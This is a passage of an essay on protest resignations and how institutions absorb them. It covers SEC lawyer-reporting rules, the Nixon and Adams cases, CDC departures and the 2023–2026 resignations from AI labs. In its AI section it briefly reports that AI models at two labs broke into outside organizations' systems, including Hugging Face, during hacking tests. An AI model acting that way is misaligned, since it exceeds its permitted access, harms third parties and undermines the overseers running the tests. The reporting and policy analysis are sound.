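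Enron, an energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after hiding its debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 307 told the SEC to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent public companies. The standards had to require lawyers to report evidence of a serious violation to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive, and then to the board if the response was inadequate. *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) quotes a complaint that some lawyers had forgotten that they work for the company and its shareholders, not its executives.

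The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) proposed to go further than Congress had asked. If the board also failed to respond properly, and an ongoing or imminent violation was likely to do substantial harm, an outside lawyer would have to:

1. withdraw at once, telling the company that this was for "professional considerations";
2. tell the SEC the same within one business day;
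3. promptly disown any document filed with the SEC that the lawyer had helped to prepare and believed might be materially false.

In-house lawyers would have to disown documents but could keep their jobs. If the violation was over, these steps would be optional. The company's chief legal officer would also have to tell any replacement that the previous lawyer had left because of professional considerations. Such a notice could have helped Kaye Scholer, though the rule would not have covered OPM, which was privately owned.

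Lawyers already cite "professional considerations" when they can't tell a judge why they want to leave a case. The phrase reveals no details, but the SEC proposed requiring it only when a lawyer had reported a violation and been ignored, so any informed reader would know what it meant.

### Objections from the bar

The SEC received 167 comment letters on the whole proposal, 44 of them from abroad. Among those that discussed noisy withdrawal, more opposed it than supported it. The SEC's 2003 release of the same title summarizes their objections, including that Congress had not asked for noisy withdrawal and that it might conflict with state ethics rules. Several foreign lawyers said that they would have to break the law at home to comply. The ABA feared "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". The New York City Bar Association (2023) recounts that it supported reporting inside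 the company but opposed noisy withdrawal.

Moser, who chaired the ABA's task force on Section 307, argued that the rules would turn lawyers from trusted counselors into informers and shift decisions from directors to lawyers. According to Mondaq's *The Pit, the Pendulum and the Legal Profession*, opponents also thought that able lawyers would avoid clients whose legal questions were hard to call, because a lawyer might be sued for staying quiet about a real violation or for reporting one that had not happened.

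The most important objection to a reporting rule is that clients would stop confiding in their lawyers, who would then have fewer chances to talk them out of breaking the law. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies are about to break the law. If lawyers keep quiet, 80 of the companies consult them and the lawyers dissuade 60, so 40 go ahead. If lawyers must report clients who ignore their advice, and every report stops the violation, only the companies that never consult a lawyer go ahead. The reporting rule prevents more violations than silence if more than 60 companies still consult a lawyer, and fewer if under 60 do.

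So the argument depends on how many clients would stop confiding in their lawyers, and how many ignore good advice now. The SEC didn't know either number. It asked for views on how often companies failed to respond properly when lawyers alerted them to violations. My example also favors the reporting rule, because it leaves out the cases where lawyers would report companies that had done nothing wrong.

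### The case for requiring it

Most of the support came from law professors. Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), three specialists in lawyers' duties when clients commit fraud, wrote to the SEC with a list of academics who broadly agreed with them. Supporters said that a board could ignore a lawyer's report if the lawyer had no further step to take. The lawyer's threat to leave noisily would resemble Comey's threat to resign in 2004, except that the law would make it credible.

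Another supporter, William Simon, thought that even tougher duties to report would be consistent with a company's real interest in confidentiality. A company's managers may want to hide a fraud, but its shareholders usually don't. This argument fit OPM poorly while it was solvent, because the two men committing the fraud also owned the company. Reporting to its board would have been useless, and only a warning to someone outside could have helped.

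### What the SEC adopted

On January 23, 2003, the SEC approved the duty to report inside the company, and the rule took effect that August. The final rule left out noisy withdrawal, which the SEC held for further comment, so it doesn't require lawyers to report anything outside the company. The SEC kept a provision that lets them reveal confidential information to the agency to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial harm.

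Supporters also disliked how the rule defined evidence of a violation. The duty begins only when it would be unreasonable for a competent lawyer not to conclude that a violation was reasonably likely. Lawyers are trained to find innocent readings of doubtful facts, so they can often argue that the duty never began. Cohen's *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley* summarizes an article in which Cramton, Cohen and Koniak nonetheless argued that the rule largely reflected duties lawyers already had.

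In 2003 the SEC also proposed an alternative that some lawyers called "noisy withdrawal lite". The outside lawyer would withdraw and tell only the company, which would have two business days to announce this on a Form 8-K, much as companies already announced an auditor's departure. If the company failed to, the lawyer could tell the SEC. Compared with the original proposal, the alternative raised the standard of evidence and dropped the duty to disown documents, though Mondaq describes it as the same proposal with a different messenger. It also addressed a problem familiar from auditors, that a company might fire the lawyer first to keep the matter quiet. A lawyer who thought the company had fired them for reporting a violation would have to tell the chief legal officer, and the company would have to disclose that too.

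A year after the vote, at a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, a speaker who strongly backed the adopted rule described practicing lawyers' fierce opposition to noisy withdrawal. The SEC seems never to have adopted either version. In March 2022 one of its commissioners, Allison Herren Lee, urged it to revisit its standards for lawyers, but no rule followed.

State rules have changed a little on when lawyers should withdraw, but not on what they can say about it. North Dakota adopted a version of the duty to assess clients, effective August 2025 (North Dakota Courts, *Rule 1.16 Declining or Terminating Representation*, 2025). Minnesota had not adopted it by July 2025, according to Wernz, and the D.C. Bar (2026) published a report for comment in March 2026. The ABA's main motive for the duty was to stop criminals from laundering money through lawyers.

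### Why auditors and lawyers differ

In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to give auditors' working papers the protection that lawyers' papers have. It called the auditor a "public watchdog" and contrasted this with the lawyer's role as a confidential adviser. Outsiders need the auditor's opinion because they don't trust the company to describe itself. A client needs to be able to tell a lawyer about a plan before carrying it out, which is also when the plan is easiest to stop.

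Each arrangement has drawbacks. Managers have reason to tell an auditor as little as possible if it may have to report them, and the auditor often finds a problem only after the money has gone. A lawyer may hear of the problem much earlier but can do little once persuasion fails, and a dishonest client can hire another lawyer who knows nothing about it. A duty to inform outsiders doesn't guarantee a better result either, as OPM's bankruptcy trustee faulted its auditor as well as its law firm.

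Under American auditing standards, a new auditor must ask the previous one about matters such as management's honesty and disagreements over accounting before accepting a client. The client has to consent, but a refusal is itself a warning. Lawyers could have a similar rule without adopting the SEC's wider one. A new lawyer owes the client the same secrecy as the old one, so the secret would stay among the client's own advisers. Such a rule would not have got OPM's earlier lenders their money back, and Goodman could have looked for a lawyer who didn't care what the old one said. But Kaye Scholer would have had a chance to refuse the work in the autumn of 1980.

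## How institutions absorb a resignation

OPM Leasing replaced its lawyers within weeks and went on defrauding lenders. An institution absorbs a resignation when it carries on much as before, and hiring a replacement is only the most obvious way to do so. Earlier cases include others, although some of them answered a refusal or a complaint rather than a resignation:

| Method | What it counters | Example |
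| --- | --- | --- |
| Find someone who will comply | The loss of a skill or a signature | Kilminster signed the Challenger launch recommendation that McDonald would not sign |
| Give a personal reason for the departure | The suspicion that something is wrong | Officials said Rotblat was leaving Los Alamos for personal reasons |
| Impose silence | The warning to outsiders | The British government cut a paragraph from Wilmshurst's letter |
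| Reorganize | The influence of objectors who remain | Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly to jobs away from NASA |
| Change the rules | The leverage of the next person to resign | Parliament ended the drugs council's guaranteed seats |
| Wait | Public attention | Axon tested facial recognition three years after its ethics board left |

None of these methods can make the resigner take part in the work. An institution may need several of them at once, because a compliant successor can't take back what the resigner has told the public, and keeping the resigner quiet doesn't replace their skills.

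### Richardson, Ruckelshaus and Bork

On the evening of October 20, 1973, Nixon's order to fire Archibald Cox, who was trying to get the White House tapes, passed to three officials in turn. Elliot Richardson had promised the Senate Judiciary Committee not to fire Cox without cause, and William Ruckelshaus had given a similar assurance. Both refused and left office. Robert Bork, who had made no such promise, took the oath as acting attorney general and signed the letter firing Cox.

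Richardson also thought that the Justice Department would suffer if Bork resigned. According to The Daily Beast's *Bork and Watergate*, Bork had announced that he would resign too, but Richardson urged him to stay, fearing that the White House would otherwise send one of its own lawyers to run the department. Brewminate's *Watergate and Nixon's Saturday Night Massacre* quotes Bork's worry that people would think he had acted "to save my job".

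Bork's reasoning resembles the older chemist's advice to George in Williams's example, which was to take the job before someone worse does. He had better grounds for it, since two colleagues who had just given up their own posts agreed with him. But his willingness to sign also spared Nixon the delay and embarrassment of looking for someone outside the department.

Nixon found an official willing to fire Cox. He also abolished the special prosecutor's office, and the White House at first claimed to have fired Ruckelshaus, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After Yates firing, Nixon's Saturday Night Massacre is recalled* recounts. By the end of the night he had absorbed both resignations, in the sense that Cox was gone and the Justice Department still had a head.

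Public protest against Nixon began within hours, according to the National Constitution Center's *The Saturday Night Massacre 40 years later*, and some of it came from his own party (Jacobs, 2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Watergate's Saturday Night Massacre gets more interesting with age* (2013) argues that this was most Americans' first close look at what the scandal was about.

Protest alone might have faded, but the court order to hand over the tapes still stood after Cox was fired, and three days later the president's lawyer said that Nixon would obey it. In November a federal judge ruled that the firing had been illegal. Cox's successor, Leon Jaworski, had a stronger guarantee of independence, because the department's new rules said that Nixon could not remove him without the support of a group of congressional leaders. In July 1974 the Supreme Court relied on that guarantee when it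 let Jaworski sue the president for more tapes, and it ruled in his favor. Nixon resigned two weeks later. In 1978 Congress wrote protection for special prosecutors into law, but it let the law lapse in 1999.

### Finding someone to drop the Adams case

In February 2025 the Justice Department had to turn to more people to get an order carried out, as Ho (2025) describes in *United States of America v. Eric Adams*. On February 10 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told Danielle Sassoon, who led the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, to drop the corruption case against New York's mayor. He said the charges had interfered with the mayor's re-election campaign and kept him from helping with immigration enforcement. He also said he had not assessed the evidence.

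Sassoon wrote to the attorney general that Adams's lawyers had in effect offered help with immigration in exchange for dropping the case, which the lawyers denied. She offered to resign if the attorney general would not reconsider. Bove accepted her resignation the next day, put two of the prosecutors on leave and moved the case to Washington. Five lawyers there who supervised or worked in the Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption cases, resigned the same day. Hagan Scotten resigned from the Manhattan office around February 14.

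On February 14 Bove gave the section's remaining career prosecutors an hour to decide among themselves who would file the motion. According to a Reuters report that Ho cites, one agreed under pressure. The department filed it that evening over the names of Bove, Antoinette Bacon and Edward Sullivan, a senior lawyer in the section.

An institution that can keep asking people until someone agrees has a large advantage. Suppose, as an invented example, that each official independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing an order. The chance that everyone refuses is about 51 percent if the institution can ask three people, 11 percent if it can ask ten and 1 percent if it can ask 20. Real refusals aren't independent. Sassoon's example may have made it easier for others to leave, while people lower down may have had more to lose.

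Bove's one-hour deadline also changed the choice, because one person who signed the motion could spare all the rest. When Justice Department leaders threatened to resign together in 2021, each person who joined strengthened the others. Someone who thought Bove's motion was wrong might still have signed it for their colleagues' sake. There may also have been rewards for signing. CREW reports that one of those who resigned said whoever signed would get a leadership post.

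The department now had its signatures, but it still needed a judge's permission to drop the case. On April 2 Ho dismissed the charges with prejudice, so the government can never bring them again. The department had wanted to keep that option and to review the case after the November election. Ho thought this would make it look as if the mayor's freedom depended on carrying out the administration's immigration policy, and wrote that "Everything here smacks of a bargain". He found no evidence that the prosecutors had acted improperly.

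Some outside groups had urged Ho to refuse the dismissal altogether, but he did not. If a single prosecutor wants to drop a case for bad reasons, a judge can refuse and the department can give the case to someone else. Ho did not have that option because the department itself wanted to drop the case, and no court can force it to prosecute.

The resignations probably helped Judge Dale Ho see what had happened in the case against Eric Adams. Both sides wanted the case dismissed, so neither had much reason to show him evidence against dismissal. Sassoon's letter and Scotten's e-mail reached him as exhibits to briefs from outsiders, including former judges. Scotten had called one of the department's reasons "transparently pretextual", and Ho reached much the same conclusion. Ho also had help from Paul Clement, an outside lawyer he had appointed, who recommended the outcome Ho chose.

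The prosecutors who resigned got only part of what they wanted. No jury will hear the case against Adams, but the government can't use the threat of new charges to control him. The resignations did little to hold back the officials involved, and the Senate narrowly confirmed Bove as a federal appeals judge in July 2025. Three more Manhattan prosecutors resigned after the department asked them to admit that refusing to drop the case was wrong. Executive Functions' *The Dangerous Legacy of the Adams Prosecution* treats the dismissal as part of a wider use of criminal law to gain leverage over policy.

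### The CDC after August 2025

On August 27, 2025, the Trump administration removed Susan Monarez, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), less than a month after she took office. She later testified that she had refused to approve changes to vaccine policy in advance. Three senior officials resigned almost immediately: Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, and Demetre Daskalakis and Daniel Jernigan, who each ran a center for infectious diseases. In e-mails, they cited budget cuts, reorganization and political interference, according to Nextgov's *3 senior leaders quit after CDC director is ousted* (2025). Michigan Public (2025) lists a fourth resignation that week, by Jennifer Layden, who ran the office for public health data.

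Houry said they had left together because "if one of us retired, it would have been a blip" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *CDC in turmoil after officials resign in protest*, 2025). She hoped the resignations would be a tipping point and called on Congress to intervene.

The next day the White House named Jim O'Neill as acting director. He was deputy to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and had no experience in medicine or public health, according to APHA. Kennedy then tried to move much of the decision-making to his department's political leaders in Washington (Owermohle and Dillinger, 2026, *Dr. Erica Schwartz confirmed as CDC’s first official director in a year*). Former CDC leaders told Bloomberg Law that the departures had given Kennedy more control over the agency (*RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Agenda Gets Boost From Key CDC Leaders’ Exit*). In January 2026, under O'Neill, the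 CDC cut the number of diseases it recommends vaccinating all children against, a change that CIDRAP's *HHS announces February shakeup in leadership* calls controversial.

It is unclear whether the officials could have prevented this by staying. Kennedy had dismissed the agency's whole vaccine committee in June, while the officials were all still in their posts. They could have objected internally and kept records, but a secretary who had just removed the director might well have dismissed them next.

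O'Neill complied, but he was not an effective manager. Staff told NPR that he was rarely at the Atlanta headquarters and left most of his duties to an aide who had finished college in 2023 (NPR's *A leadership vacuum adds to strains on the CDC* (2026)). White House officials also grew unhappy with him, and he left in February 2026. His second-in-command, Ralph Abraham, quit just over a week later, after less than two months in the job (CIDRAP's *Senior CDC official resigns abruptly*).

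By August 2026 the CDC had lost more than 3,000 people, over a quarter of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate confirms Dr. Erica Schwartz as CDC director* (2026). Its health alerts to doctors had slowed, and its flagship weekly report was publishing far fewer articles. The staff losses came mostly from layoffs and other departures, so they can't show the effect of four resignations. A health department spokesman said staffing was in line with the years before the pandemic. Jernigan told NPR that the loss of staff may not be felt "until there's a big emergency". If he is right, the CDC could seem to have absorbed the departures for years, and nobody will be able to check whether it has unless an emergency comes.

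A federal judge halted some of the policies within the year. The March 2026 order stopped Kennedy's vaccine changes and blocked his appointments to the committee. The government appealed, and its lawyer told the appeals court on October 6 that the committee could not meet because a judge might block any new members too (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one appeals judge couldn't tell what authority the order rested on, so the block may not last.

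Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs the Senate health committee, also used his vote as leverage. He supported Erica Schwartz, a new director with a long record of running vaccination programs, after the health department agreed to changes at the CDC and edited a claim about vaccines and autism on its website. Cassidy had worried about the director's independence since Monarez's removal. The resignations may have added to that worry, but pediatricians had sued Kennedy before anyone resigned, and the Republicans' own pollster was telling them that opposing vaccines would cost them votes in November.

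### Who leaves, and what happens to the work

Researchers can test part of Hirschman's prediction, that exit weakens voice, by looking at who leaves after a change of government. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, used federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011 and found, as Cameron and de Figueiredo mention, that senior officials at odds with a new president were more likely to leave. Vacancies at the top also seemed to encourage executives one level down to stay, in hope of promotion. This makes a senior resignation easier to absorb, because the people best placed to take over have a reason not to object.

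Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found that political appointees changed with the president's party, but career civil servants as a whole did not. There could still be extra departures among a small number of senior people, but most civil servants who disagree with a president evidently stay.

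The government can also lose money when officials stay on under a president of the other party. Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same procurement officers under presidents of both parties and found larger cost overruns on their contracts when the other party held the White House. The difference was about 8 percent of the average overrun, or $8,000 if the average overrun is $100,000. They attribute this to lower morale. Hirschman's scheme has no obvious place for people who neither leave nor complain but try less hard. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult and her colleagues later added this response and called it neglect.

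Mass replacement can do more visible damage. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, studied close mayoral elections in Brazil. When a new party narrowly won, it replaced more of the staff in municipal schools, and pupils' test scores there fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations. Scores did not fall in local schools outside the mayor's control. A drop of that size would move an average pupil down only two or three places in a group of 100. Most of the staff were not protesting, so the study shows the harm that losing experienced people can do, but not what happens when those people were also critics.

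None of this research measures complaints, which is the part of Hirschman's prediction that matters most here. The 2025 cases suggest that exit can strengthen voice for a short time. Others resigned within days of Sassoon, and each letter added to the public record. Afterwards, far fewer people were left to object. The Public Integrity Section had more than 30 lawyers at the start of 2025 and only a handful within months, though the department had reassigned many of them. At the CDC, complaint seems to have moved outside the agency. Dismissed employees formed a group to track the changes, and serving officials talked to reporters anonymously. These officials could inform the public this way, but they couldn't refuse to sign something without being identified.

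A better test would measure how often staff objected before and after a prominent colleague resigned, and compare the change with that in similar offices where no prominent colleague had resigned. The government's annual staff survey includes a question about whether employees feel able to report suspected lawbreaking without reprisal, which would provide some of the evidence, but the administration canceled the survey for 2025.

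## What public resignations from AI labs have produced so far

Researchers have been publicly resigning from AI labs since 2023, and the labs have mostly carried on. Six of these resignations can be judged by the same four measures as the older cases, including whether a decision changed and what the person gave up by leaving. Cause and effect are unusually hard to separate for the AI resignations. For example, the one that drew the most attention came in September 2026, weeks after AI systems at two labs had broken into other organizations' computers during tests.

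### Hinton, Leike and Sharma

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had believed that machines as capable as people were decades away, but no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. But Hinton said Google had acted very responsibly, so he doesn't meet Weisband and Franck's test, which requires criticism of the institution. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

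President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Hinton's warning may have contributed to both, but ChatGPT had already been out for five months when he left Google, and a widely signed letter in March had called for a six-month pause in development. Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed and said the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and later that month set up a board safety committee that included Altman. It also dropped contract terms that had let it cancel the shares of departing staff who refused to promise never to criticize it, but this followed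 a Vox report on the terms. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026 and wanted to write and study poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quotes his fear of a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. Sharma also said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Because he named no decision that Anthropic should have made differently, it's hard to say what the company could have changed in response, and it does not appear to have changed anything. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI the same week, had a much more specific objection. She opposed advertising in ChatGPT because users tell it about their illnesses and relationships, and advertisers could exploit that.

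### Turner and Liguori

Two people left Google DeepMind over military work it had already agreed to do. One of them, safety researcher Alex Turner, explained in a blog post on July 15, 2026 that he resigned because Google had signed a Pentagon contract that, he said, contained no restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance.

Turner had tried to influence the contract from inside. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the work. Hassabis's office passed it to policy staff, and Turner says it stayed there until Google signed. About 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the deal too. Turner's one success came before he left, when he persuaded Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute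 with the Pentagon. After leaving, he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team, and in July he was unemployed.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's Pentagon contract and Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies computing and AI tools to Israel's military. In her letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human". She had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal in April, combining sick leave with holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

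Google still had the Pentagon contract three months after Turner's post, and nothing suggests that it has reconsidered since Liguori left. Turner did reveal promises that managers had made to staff in private. Liguori's reasons are closer to Rotblat's. She did not want to help kill people, and by leaving she avoided doing so, whatever Google did next.

### Coxon's post

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had worked for about three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they kept racing because they believed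 any rival would be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, that is, making it reliably pursue what people want. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other safety researchers at Anthropic, also backed Coxon's account.

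Coxon's most quoted claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Colleagues are well placed to confirm that people in the field believe this, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the belief is true. The belief was also already public. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5 percent chance on human extinction or something similarly bad, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 1 in 4 chance of AI going "really, really badly". Hubinger's remark about the missing plan was probably the most useful thing the episode produced, and he made it without resigning.

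Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and ten weeks before the company went public. He kept his shares in OpenAI. In November, when a Stanford professor asked him why, he answered "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. People mocked him for it, and a few days later he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organizations. The mockery was understandable, but it partly overlooked that the shares gave him a reason to keep quiet, since a shareholder who asks governments to slow his company down stands to lose money if they listen.

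### How far the warnings spread

Lichtenberg gives over 100 million views for Coxon's post within days, 6.1 million for Leike's, and roughly 1 million for Sharma's. Sharma's count covers only the first 48 hours, which makes it fairer to compare with Coxon's first few days than a later total would be. Huamani writes that Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people, which is almost certainly too high. X counts a view each time the post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several views, and people who scroll past without reading are included.

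The explanations offered for the difference could all be partly right. One is that Coxon's colleagues confirmed his account within hours, while still employed. Another is public mood. Polls turned against data centers in February and March 2026, when Sharma was leaving, and by September 64 percent of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. Many people who worried about their electricity bills were probably ready to hear something bad about the companies responsible.

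The third explanation is chance. In what economists call an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgment and copy what others have visibly done. Suppose people decide one after another whether a warning deserves attention. Each can see the earlier decisions, and each person's own judgment is right 60 percent of the time. If the first two both say yes, the third should say yes even with private doubts, because two opinions outweigh one, and so should everyone after that. If the warning doesn't deserve attention, there is still a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the first two will both say yes, and the endorsements that follow add no information. A true warning can also spread, or fail to spread, in this way.

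Coxon's later posts are a small test of these explanations. On November 13 he wrote that a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors, which showed training becoming more efficient at an accelerating rate, had been a major factor in his leaving. The chart had no numbers on its vertical axis, and Coxon said he would have liked to discuss the actual figures but would keep to his confidentiality agreement. The post drew just over a million views, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026), about 1 percent of the first post's total. By then Coxon was famous and the public was at least as hostile to the industry, so a well-known author and a receptive public were evidently not enough to match the first post's reach. This is only weak evidence that the first post spread by chance, because a chart without numbers is also harder to get excited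 about.

### What was already under way

The events of the summer explain much of what followed Coxon's post. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. About a week after OpenAI announced this, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Before Coxon resigned, both companies had already paused some of their training or testing while they investigated, so his post can't have caused the pauses.

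Also in July, employees of the leading labs signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300, perhaps because people kept signing. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and co-founders of Anthropic. Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki published an essay that favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Coxon was therefore asking for something that many people with more authority had already asked for without resigning.

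Congress had started too. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the main proposals, which look like this in order of date:

| Proposal | Date | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Act | Introduced July 23 | Require audits, and let the government suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 23 | Make companies keep a way to shut their systems down |
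| Ban proposed by Sanders and Casar | Announced September 3 | Permanently ban superintelligence |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced September 9 | Produce federal guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents |
| Revised Thune–Klobuchar bill | First version 2023, revision still in draft in September | Make companies legally responsible for reducing their models' harms |

Only the last two could owe anything to Coxon, and the sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited Hugging Face.

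### What the post may have changed

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) goes too far in crediting Coxon with uniting three senators, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, behind one bill. Thune and Klobuchar had been working together since 2023. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported two days after Coxon's September 8 post that senators might introduce a bill the following week, so work on it had almost certainly begun before the post. But within about 48 hours of the post, Cruz, who had recently tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell", and the post may well have persuaded senators to move faster.

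If so, the effect didn't last. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators then left for the election recess without advancing a broad AI package. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared a committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

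Amodei's essay of September 12, which urged a slower pace of development, is a better candidate for an effect of Coxon's post. He published it four days after the post, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. A little evidence suggests that he wrote it in a hurry. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team as saying that the essay's ideas were "so new" that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. But Amodei's co-founders had signed a letter about pacing in July, and Anthropic had just spent weeks dealing with its own models' break-ins. Unless someone at Anthropic says that Coxon prompted the essay, one can claim at most that he affected its timing.

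The essay did not lead to rules either. Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, including Amodei and Altman, on measures such as internal and external safety auditors.

Coxon's influence is easiest to see in New York, where the City Council held a hearing on AI on October 5. He testified in person and Turner testified remotely, along with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The resignations helped put company officials in front of legislators who could question them. Coxon told the council that a "kill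 switch" for AI systems might help in the short term but that development of the most advanced models had to slow down.

Menin said that the world had learned of AI's potential dangers because of whistleblowers. This overstates their role, since the public heard about that summer's break-ins largely from the companies. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) links the hearing to the break-ins. But whistleblowers do seem to have influenced what the council proposed. One bill would protect employees and some contractors who report dangerous AI practices, and another would give people 25 percent of any fines that result from their complaints. A third, described in Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*, would require outside checks and a human-controlled shutdown for AI systems used in the city, with penalties of up to $25,000 per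 violation. The council does not seem to have voted on any of these bills by early December.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, the poll can't separate voters who feared superintelligence from those who feared a data center near their homes. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, an issue Coxon had not campaigned on.

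By December 4 Congress had passed none of the proposals for controlling the most advanced models. Democrats planned to act after taking over in January, but this will probably be difficult, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), partly because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress. A law passed in 2027 would follow the break-ins, the letter, the essay and the election as well as the resignations, so it would be very hard to tell how much any one of them had contributed.

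The number of views has been a poor guide to results. Leike's post had a small fraction of Coxon's audience, yet OpenAI set up its safety committee within two weeks of it, although it also disbanded the team Leike had wanted it to support. Anthropic went on to raise $81 billion on November 18 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock market debut on record. The next day Coxon joined protesters outside its headquarters in San Francisco and called on it to refuse to build systems that improve themselves, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He said only political action would slow the companies down.

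Ten days earlier, at Stanford, Coxon had been less sure. He said he was not convinced that he would have had less impact by "staying and doing safety research", and he left open the possibility of returning to a lab. He had worked on making models more capable, so even if he had stayed, he would have had to change jobs to do safety research.

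## How far the precedents carry over to AI labs

Coxon wasn't sure that leaving had done more good than staying. The older cases can help with that question only if AI labs resemble the institutions in them. Anyone who urges AI researchers to follow Rotblat or the General Electric engineers is relying on something like this argument:

1. The person who resigns knows something important that outsiders don't.
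2. Resigning costs enough that outsiders believe the objection.
3. The person is free to say what they know.
4. Someone with the power to act is listening.
5. The institution would struggle to replace the person.

It would follow that a public resignation from an AI lab is likely to change something. Not every resignation needs all five. Someone who only wants to warn the public can be easy to replace, and someone who only wants to withhold a skill can do so without saying a word. In the older cases, each premise sometimes held and sometimes failed:

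| Premise | Held | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside knowledge | Gilbert, on Israel and aid to Gaza | The three diplomats who left over Iraq |
| Cost | The General Electric engineers, who gave up careers | Trump appointees with two weeks left in their jobs |
| Freedom to speak | Parnas, who explained his reasons in eight essays | OPM Leasing's lawyers |
| A listener with power | Ernst & Young, whose letter reached investors and the SEC | Pollard, whose old office helped to run the inquiry |
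| Hard to replace | The vet on Britain's drugs council | The prosecutors in the Adams case |

Ernst & Young probably came closest to satisfying all five, and even then Super Micro found another auditor in 25 days.

### What insiders know

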